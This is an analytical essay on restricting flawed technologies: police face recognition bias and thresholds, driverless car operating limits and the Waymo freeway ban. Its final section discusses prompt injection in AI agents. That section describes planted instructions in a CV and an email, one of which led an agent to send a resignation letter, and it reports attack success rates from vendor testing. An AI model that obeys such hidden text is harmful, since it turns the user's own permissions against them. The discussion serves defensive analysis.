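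The size of the database matters as much as the threshold. British police can search about 19 million images. If a program wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, each search for someone who isn't in the database would produce 19 false matches on average. The laboratory's database was about a hundredth of that size, so its false positive rates are probably lower than police would get at the same threshold. Its photos were also mostly clear, unlike many security camera stills.

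### The best algorithms and the ones police use

The main public tests of face recognition software come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs algorithms that companies submit. In December 2019 NIST published a study of how error rates varied by age, sex and race, and found differences in most algorithms. When the algorithms checked whether two photos showed the same person, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

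According to NIST's summary of the study, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), some developers supplied highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. So as early as 2019, the flaw affected only some products, and a police force could have avoided much of it by buying a better one.

The best products have improved since then. Slides by NIST's Grother describe "broad durable gains" and chart a falling error rate for one American company, Rank One Computing, between 2017 and 2026. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that in NIST's latest search test its algorithm came first in searches of police photos, including one against 12 million people, and placed in the top tier for fairness in false positives. IDEMIA chose which results to advertise, but NIST ran the tests.

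Grother's slides also warn about the risk of using a legacy algorithm, and British police are an example. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* compares versions that Cognitec submitted to NIST. The false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024. British police last upgraded their Cognitec algorithm in 2021. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it before dropping it in 2025.

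A defendant therefore can't use NIST's results to judge how reliable the match against them was, unless the police disclose which version they ran and at what threshold. Even a current test covers only part of the problem. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of running results, reports that missed matches depend heavily on image quality, and a new algorithm doesn't improve the images from a shop's bad camera.

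### A ban, an accuracy test and a limit on arrests

San Francisco's May 2019 ordinance bans city departments, including the police, from obtaining or using face recognition or any information from it. It sets no accuracy level at which the ban would end, so only new legislation can lift it.

A 2021 Virginia law barred local police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute "expressly" authorised it (Code of Virginia). Legislators replaced it a year later with a law that allowed 14 uses, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a dead body. *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, noted that Virginia would be the first state to require NIST testing of police software.

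The 2022 law required an algorithm to score "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report and to show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Suppliers also had to provide new NIST assessments every year. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) required police to confirm that their algorithm was the one that had passed, which is a sensible answer to the problem of outdated versions.

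The 98% figure is the share of people in the database whom the software finds, so it doesn't limit how often the software wrongly matches someone who isn't in it. In the British test, Cognitec's software found 99.0% of people at a threshold of 0.80, but it falsely listed someone in 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database. Only Virginia's second condition could have excluded such a product, and the law didn't define "minimal". *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, in a Georgetown law journal, also criticised the accuracy test, which a supplier could pass on a single set of data.

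Virginia's law also barred police from citing a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant. A defendant could still use a match as evidence of innocence.

Nobody knows how well these rules would have worked, because police hardly used face recognition. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, three of 154 departments said they had used it without reporting it. The most common reasons for not considering it were a lack of money and never having thought of it. Only eight answers cited difficulty with the state's policy or reporting rules. The State Police had the software but reported no searches, and gave it up in March 2024.

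The department was supposed to recommend improvements based on how accurate the searches were for different groups, but with no searches to analyse, it recommended none. The 2022 law expired on July 1, 2026 (Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, *2026 Legislative Update*, 2026), and the 2021 near-ban came back into force. Virginia therefore had no evidence from local use when it lifted the restriction or when it restored it.

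An expiry date is still a reasonable safeguard for a law like this, because it forces legislators to act if they want police to keep the technology. But the state needed to run a trial before the deadline that was large enough to measure errors. It could have paid a few departments to run searches and record which candidate matches were correct.

Detroit's rule came from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, a Black man whom police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched his driving licence photo to a poor security camera image, but he was innocent. Under the June 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or solely on a photo lineup that follows directly from one.

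The second prohibition deals with the risk that a lineup will repeat the software's mistake. The software has already searched a huge number of faces for the one most like the culprit's, so a witness may pick the same innocent lookalike for the same reason. The lineup therefore isn't independent evidence, and the two identifications together are much weaker than they appear. Police need evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone location data or stolen goods.

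The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition, as of March 2026. In one case, police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking. Camera footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented the arrest, but an officer would also have prevented it by comparing her with the footage.

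Detroit's rule would need the least revision of the three as the software improves. It lets police use a good match as a lead, and it adds little work in cases where they would look for other evidence anyway. Its weakness is that it depends on officers resisting automation bias.

### The British threshold that police reversed

The Police National Database has offered face searches for more than a decade. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, puts the number at about 25,000 a month in its *Summary* (2025). Police run these retrospective searches after a crime. Live face recognition, by contrast, scans people as they pass a camera.

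The National Physical Laboratory found large differences in how often searches for people who weren't in the database still produced a candidate.

| Person in the photo | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| White woman | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Asian man | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Asian woman | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% |
| Black man | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
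| Black woman | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women. The exact ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women is so close to zero, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The person harmed is the one the software wrongly lists, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the photo.

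These rates affect how likely a result is to be false. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for white women and 1,000 for Black women, and 100 of the women in each set are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software would find about 99 of the 100 in each set. It would also list someone falsely in about one of the other 900 searches for white women and 89 of the other 900 for Black women. About 1% of the searches that returned a result for white women would therefore give police a false lead, compared with 47% for Black women.

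Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the public did. In December 2025 Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. The council learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

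That drop is much larger than the laboratory's results would suggest, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in the test lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Real camera stills may score lower than the laboratory's clear photos, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches. Or most of the lost leads may have been false, in which case the forces were complaining about losing bad results. Police could have investigated a sample of the lost leads to find out, but neither they nor the Home Office appears to have published such a check.

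The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. But the Home Office said that at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

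The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many innocent people officers questioned because of them. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected police commissioners, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

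In its defence, the Home Office cited human checks. A trained operator reviews every candidate, an investigator reviews the operator's choice, and police must find other evidence before acting. These requirements resemble Detroit's rule, but they came from guidance instead of a court settlement. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system.

The inspectors' report of November 2026 shows that police checks on matches don't always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not evidence. Some didn't investigate enough further before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the result. Inspectors also found people searching with blurred photos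 or photos containing several faces. A rule that police must confirm each match is therefore a poor reason to tolerate a low threshold, at least until forces can show that their officers follow it.

The other promised remedy, a new algorithm, is late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to enter use in 2026. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, which the Home Office published on November 4, 2026, says forces can start adopting it in 2027 and calls it "without bias". The ministry had earlier said, more carefully, that police could use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups.

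Even the old software could avoid biased false matches. At a threshold of 0.90, it produced no false positives for anyone in the test, but it missed the right person in 13% of searches for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people. A better algorithm should give police more correct matches at such a setting, which would reduce the incentive to lower the threshold, but police could still lower it. The government should publish the operating threshold and require a new test for each demographic group before anyone changes it.

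Whether a test finds "no significant variation" also depends on its size, because a small test can miss a real difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory recorded a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women, but judged the differences too small to count as statistically significant with 401 volunteers. At 25,000 searches a month, a gap of that size could still affect many people. A useful standard would state the largest gap it allows and require enough volunteers to detect a larger one.

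The November announcement also promised laws requiring independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee will examine police technology more broadly (*New inquiry*, 2026). Until the new algorithm arrives, police will presumably keep searching with the old one.

### If the software becomes accurate

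Supporters can argue that better accuracy should end the bans. If a city banned a product because it confused Black women with one another, and a new product rarely does, the ban has lost its original justification and now prevents police from identifying criminals. The potential benefits are large. According to the Home Office, fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area also fell by 10.5% from the year before, though other things may have contributed.

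Opponents reply that police surveillance is objectionable even when it identifies everyone correctly. A system that correctly names everyone at a protest would deter more people from protesting than one that often gets names wrong. The Georgetown article criticised Virginia's 2022 bill for not addressing this problem. Colorado's bill barred police from using face recognition to record people exercising their free speech rights, and Washington's barred them from using it to identify people for having taken part in lawful activity.

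The Home Office says police used live face recognition at London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2026 to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. Even if all 86 identifications were correct, police stopped 79 people whom they did not arrest for a breach. Many people would think this worthwhile at a crowded public event, while others would object to police scanning the whole crowd, and a lower error rate can't resolve that disagreement.

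The reply is much stronger against live scanning than against retrospective searches. A live camera scans everyone who passes, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A retrospective search starts from a particular crime and photo, so it is closer to checking a fingerprint, although the people in the database may object to being there. The British inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, and a better algorithm would make searches of those images more effective.

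If a ban on police face recognition is defended only because of errors, the case for it should weaken as the errors shrink, and its supporters should be willing to say what evidence would change their minds. Supporters who also object to surveillance need to argue for that separately, preferably from the start, or they will seem to be changing their reasons to keep a ban they always wanted. San Francisco's supervisors gave both kinds of reason in 2019, citing racial injustice, to which biased errors contribute, and the threat of continuous government monitoring. Even if much of the first reason no longer applied, the second could still justify the ban. Supporters would then have to defend it as a limit on police power, which is a stronger argument against cameras on every street than against a search for one murder suspect.

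The condition for lifting a restriction also depends on the reason for it. A better score in a NIST test can address concerns about errors, but concerns about surveillance call for legal limits on whom police may look for and who sees the results. Virginia's restored law, for example, sets conditions that do not depend on accuracy. Any future statute that authorises local police to use face recognition must keep the system under the department's exclusive control and require a warrant for access to its data.

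## Driverless cars: limits on speed, roads and weather

Limits on where and when a car may drive itself suit flaws that appear only in some conditions. A car that drives badly in thick fog may still be safe on a clear day, and its owner can use it then without first solving the fog problem. A company can also keep its driverless cars off the roads they handle badly. Police can't as easily keep facial recognition software away from the faces it confuses, because they have little control over whose face appears in a security camera still.

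### Drawing a line the car can recognise

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' list *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) shows how much these limits varied among the three companies allowed to put self-driving vehicles into public use in March 2025.

| Company | Roads | Hours | Speed and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways in and between certain urban areas | Daytime | Up to 40 mph; no heavy fog, heavy smoke, floods or snowstorms |
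| Nuro | Two counties south of San Francisco | Any time | 25–35 mph; light rain and light to moderate fog allowed |
| Waymo | Parts of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County | Any time | All speeds, all rain and fog |

Mercedes-Benz built its automated driving system for freeway traffic jams, so it is limited to 40 mph, and someone in the driver's seat has to take over when prompted. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

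An operating limit works only if the car, or the company directing it, can tell when the car is about to cross it. Limits on speed and road type are easy to apply because the car measures its own speed and a map shows which roads are freeways. Construction zones are much harder because crews set them up overnight and move them. If a car has a flaw that makes it miss construction zones, a rule against entering them achieves nothing, because the car will break the rule whenever the flaw appears. The regulator has to bar the car from a larger set of roads that it does recognise, such as all freeways, which also rules out a lot of safe driving.

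### How a company gets its limits widened in California

The California DMV decides where and when a driverless car may operate. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that Waymo still needed the commission's approval to start in San Diego after the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025.

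Companies usually widen their limits in small steps. In 2018, Waymo got California's first permit to test without a driver. Route Fifty's *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (2018) described the test area as a few Silicon Valley towns, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. Waymo took another seven years to start offering freeway trips to the public in Los Angeles.

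The current rules date from April 2026. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company with a permit must file an amended application, with a fee of $3,275, before it does any of the following:

- drives on a new type of road or in a new area
- changes its days or hours
- drops a weather restriction or other condition listed in its permit
- raises its top speed by more than 15 mph
- adds a new vehicle model or changes the level of automation

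For an ordinary car, the company must first drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended operating area. It also submits an updated safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, covering cybersecurity, AI safety and three other areas. The company certifies that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the limits, and signs its reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV may ask for more data or consult outside experts. It must approve a complete application if it concludes from the testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury.

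The California DMV relies heavily on each company's own account. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that applicants describe how their evidence supports the safety case but don't have to submit all of it, because it can be technical and lengthy. The department also accepts that no single safety standard exists for these systems, so each company chooses and explains its own standards and methods. That is reasonable in a young industry, but it makes applications hard to compare.

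The allowance for speed is harder to defend. The rule's wording would let a company with approval for 35 mph go to 50 mph without a new application. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car would need about twice the distance to stop.

### UN Regulation 157: from 60 to 130 km/h

In June 2020, a United Nations forum where governments agree common vehicle standards adopted Regulation 157, the first binding international rule for cars that let the driver look away from the road. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. The main limit in the original text was a top speed of 60 km/h. The text also allowed the systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Together, these limits meant that drivers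 could in practice use the systems only in motorway traffic jams.

In June 2022 the forum raised the maximum to 130 km/h and permitted automated lane changes, effective January 2023. It can't have based the change on a long record of safe driving at 60 km/h, because Honda had leased about 100 cars with such a system in Japan and Mercedes-Benz had started selling its version, Drive Pilot, in Germany only the month before.

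Instead, each manufacturer declares the top speed of its system and must show a national approval authority that the system is safe at that speed. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis, and a test body tests the car in situations such as a stationary obstacle in its lane or another car cutting in.

The system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. The regulation's guidance assumes that when a car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the brakes reached full force instantly, this driver would need about 38 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 127 metres from 130 km/h. A system whose sensors reliably detect a stopped car at 80 metres could therefore be safe at 60 km/h and dangerous at 130 km/h with the same software.

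Higher speeds also make the handover to the driver harder. After the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins stopping the car. In that time the car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

Manufacturers have raised their systems' top speeds much more slowly than the rule allows. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at 60 km/h in December 2021, and BMW began offering a 60 km/h system in its 7 Series in 2024. In December 2024, two and a half years after the ceiling rose to 130 km/h, Germany approved a version of Drive Pilot for 95 km/h in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. Mercedes-Benz called it the fastest system of its kind in a production car.

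Raising the maximum speed early did little harm, because no car could use the higher speed until it had passed testing at that speed. A carmaker's car can go faster as soon as it qualifies, even if competitors' cars perform badly. By contrast, the EU AI Act does not relax its rules for the maker of a good hiring tool.

### Cruise: bad driving and bad disclosure

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

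The first impact would have been difficult for any driver to avoid, but the dragging was a software failure. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of where the woman was. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a minor collision because that is normally sensible.

Cruise also failed to give the authorities a full account of the crash. Staff met DMV officials the next day and tried to show them a video of it, but did not mention the dragging. The DMV said it had not seen that part of the video and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that connection problems had probably interrupted the playback, and that staff had wrongly relied on the video instead of describing the dragging. Cruise later admitted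 giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It said that Cruise's cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The two failures needed different remedies. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. That fixed the known driving flaw within about five weeks, but no software update could show that Cruise would report the next crash honestly. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. An undated California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both kinds of permit.

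A regulator that relies on companies to describe their own evidence is right to treat concealment as seriously as bad driving. But the suspension is weak evidence of how regulators handle a technical flaw, because nobody knows how long it would have lasted if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 are a much clearer case, since the DMV hasn't accused the company of hiding anything. On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, an internal safety committee then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it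 responded to closures.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Better sensors would help with the first problem but not the second, because a car may detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid the other hazard.

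Waymo stopped freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 cars. Such a software recall doesn't usually take cars off the road for long, because Waymo owns them all and can update them itself. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo had installed it on every driverless car by June 29. Freeway rides resumed on June 25 according to Waymo's filing, but in late July according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), perhaps because the company brought the service back gradually.

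Waymo's update did not end the incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. The earlier filing lists 13 incidents in just over five weeks in April and May, compared with these 11 in under six weeks. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the update made the failure rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

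Two incidents in early November drew the DMV's attention. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

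On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars repeatedly entered areas where people were working. He said the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

The order became public on November 17. By then Waymo had also stopped freeway rides elsewhere, which its spokesperson said was "to evaluate our performance". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. City service continued everywhere, at more than half a million trips a week.

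California's DMV had only recently gained express authority for such a narrow response. Its April rules authorise targeted restrictions on a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Waymo lost access to one type of road, not its whole driverless service as Cruise did over one crash and its aftermath.

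### What would end the freeway bar

The conditions for lifting this restriction are among the clearest in the cases so far. Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits. Under the rules, the DMV "shall lift" the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies. Waymo can also request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

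Neither the DMV's statement nor the rules specify a number of miles or a tolerable failure rate for meeting the condition, and Potter notes that the DMV has given no timeline. After two rounds of corrective action failed to fix the problem, the DMV would be unwise to accept another description of a software update. It could ask how the cars performed at a large number of real closures, including night-time ones where crews had just put out the cones.

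Waymo can collect that evidence because the DMV barred only cars without a driver, so the company can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A restriction that stops all use of a system also stops anyone learning whether it has improved. When Virginia's police face recognition law was due to expire, there were no searches to analyse.

The bar also means that the DMV, not Waymo, now decides when the company's cars can return to freeways in California. In the spring, according to the filing, Waymo's own committees chose when to leave the freeways, and the company went back once it had its fix. In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Waymo apparently still decides when to return, unless other authorities step in.

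### Recalls with and without a fix

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a fix, which was not ready by November 30. In the meantime, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways.

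The other recall concerns police and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend any driverless car whose driving system is under an open federal recall. If the freeway recall covers every Waymo car, the DMV could apparently have suspended all of them in the state. That would have achieved little, because the unfixed flaw concerns freeways and the cars were no longer using them.

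Waymo used a similar stopgap in the spring, tightening its weather limits while it developed a remedy for cars that might slow down at standing water and then drive into it anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came upon a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's California permit had allowed "all rain, fog, and other conditions", so the company's own weather limits became stricter than the state's.

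Waymo's handling of school buses shows what can happen when a company relies on a fix alone. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop, then set off again while the lights were still flashing. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stay off the roads when pupils were commonly travelling. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the federal regulator, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it had a software fix.

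Waymo updated the software and reported the recall in December 2025. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The school district's proposal was a sensible operating limit because it relied on the time of day, which a car can't misread, and would have protected children whether or not the software worked. Waymo would also have lost some of its busiest hours, which is presumably why a company would prefer an update.

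### A good average and an unfixed flaw

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter also cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Even if these figures somewhat overstate the benefit, a large reduction in injuries is a strong reason to keep the cars running in cities.

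The figures don't show whether the cars are safe around freeway construction, because a good average can hide a bad result in a rare situation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driverless car has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on 99% of its miles and ten times as many on the other 1%. If human drivers crash equally often on both, the car's overall rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.199 of the human rate. That is about 80% fewer injury crashes overall, even though the car is far more dangerous than a human driver on that 1%.

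The incidents that led to the freeway ban could hardly have affected the 82% figure. The autumn incidents happened after the data ended, and none of them injured anybody, so they wouldn't count as injury crashes. Illegally passing a school bus doesn't count either unless the car hits someone. Public freeway trips are also a small part of the data, since Waymo introduced them in Los Angeles in November 2025 and stopped them for more than a month before the data ended.

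Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a good average safety record is not enough, because a car can reduce total harm and still drive negligently in particular situations or shift risk onto vulnerable people. Road workers, for example, benefit from safer traffic like everyone else, but a car that drives between the cones endangers them in an area that is supposed to be closed to traffic.

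Koopman has also criticised the human averages used in such comparisons because they include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking. A new robotaxi could therefore beat the average and still do worse than a sober person in a new car. That objection matters for judging how good the technology could be, but it matters less to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because some of the trips they replace would have involved tired drivers and old cars. Two more basic problems are that Waymo conducts the comparison itself and that 270 million miles is still not many for measuring something as rare as a death.

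Waymo's side also has a reasonable argument. People drive into construction zones too, and crashes there kill hundreds of Americans every year. If Waymo's cars enter closed lanes less often than human drivers do, barring them could put road workers in more danger. Riders who switch to an ordinary taxi would also lose any safety advantage the robotaxi had.

Waymo's failures come in clusters, which makes them more dangerous than the same number of separate human mistakes. Five cars made the same error in Phoenix on April 19, seven in the Bay Area on May 18 and three near Burlingame on November 5. All the cars run similar software, so if one misreads a layout of cones, the next will probably misread it too, and a crew that has just dodged one car may have to dodge several more.

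The most useful figure would be the share of road closures that the cars handle correctly, compared with the share for human drivers. Waymo's June recall report lists the closures its cars entered but not how many they passed safely, so the DMV will need that count from the company to judge whether the next fix has worked.

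## AI agents that can be hijacked by the text they read

Keeping an AI agent that reads email away from prompt injection is harder than restricting a driverless car to roads it handles well, because anyone can send the agent an email with instructions hidden in the text. Many restrictions therefore limit what an agent can do after it has read hostile text.

### Why developers can't simply patch it

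An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or an email account. Suppose a recruiter asks one to score job applications. The agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the text of each CV into a single sequence and gives it to the model. The model can output a request to use a tool, for example to send an email, and the software carries it out with the recruiter's permissions. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the model follows that text, the candidate gains some control over the recruiter's system.

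Programmers can fix SQL injection and similar bugs by separating data from instructions, and some processors label memory by purpose to enforce the same separation. A language model has no such boundary between the two. Developers can train it to resist known attacks or add filters that block known phrases, but a reworded attack may get past either defence.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its permissions to do what they lack permission to do themselves. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that a successful attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow.

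OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. Another model, which OpenAI had trained to find attacks, planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent, but still concluded that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

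OpenAI has since sounded a little more hopeful, but it has not withdrawn that statement. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist manipulation better than a person, though using one may not always be practical or affordable. It also reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on office workers. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing. Filters usually miss these attacks because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI responds by limiting the damage a successful attack can do, much as a shop caps the refunds a customer service worker can give.

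David C's December 2025 warning predates the models tested below. But it is based on how language models process text, so a good test score doesn't refute it.

### How often attacks succeed

VentureBeat reviewed the 2026 safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the companies test their agents too differently for their results to be compared quickly.

Anthropic's unusually detailed *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, counts an attack as successful if the agent follows the planted instruction. The safeguards in the last column are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier, a program that blocks actions it flags as dangerous.

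| Task | Attempts allowed | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, attacks from public contests | Up to 15 | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Not given |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, newer automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
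| Operating a computer's screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |

The two coding tests used the same model and the same 40 scenarios, and only the attacker changed. Before the second test, the security company Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate rose from about 9% to 57%. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the model resists attacks well or that the attacker is weak.

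Anthropic considers the coding tests much harsher than real life, because the attacker practised on the test's own scenarios, while a criminal usually doesn't know how a target has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. That is a fair point about an attack on one company, but it matters less for an attacker who can practise on their own copy of a popular product and then email everyone who uses it. In the contest-based test, 0.1% of attacks worked on the first attempt. At that rate, an email sent to a million people with such an agent would hijack about a thousand agents. The real number could be far higher or lower, because an email that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others.

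All of the newer attacker's successes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a misuse filter that passes suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and it passed on about 64% of the requests in that test. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, although the filter may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier cases. Customers get both models, so the combined figure is the one that matters to them. The test also shows that a safeguard against one risk, in this case misuse, can make another, such as hijacking, worse.

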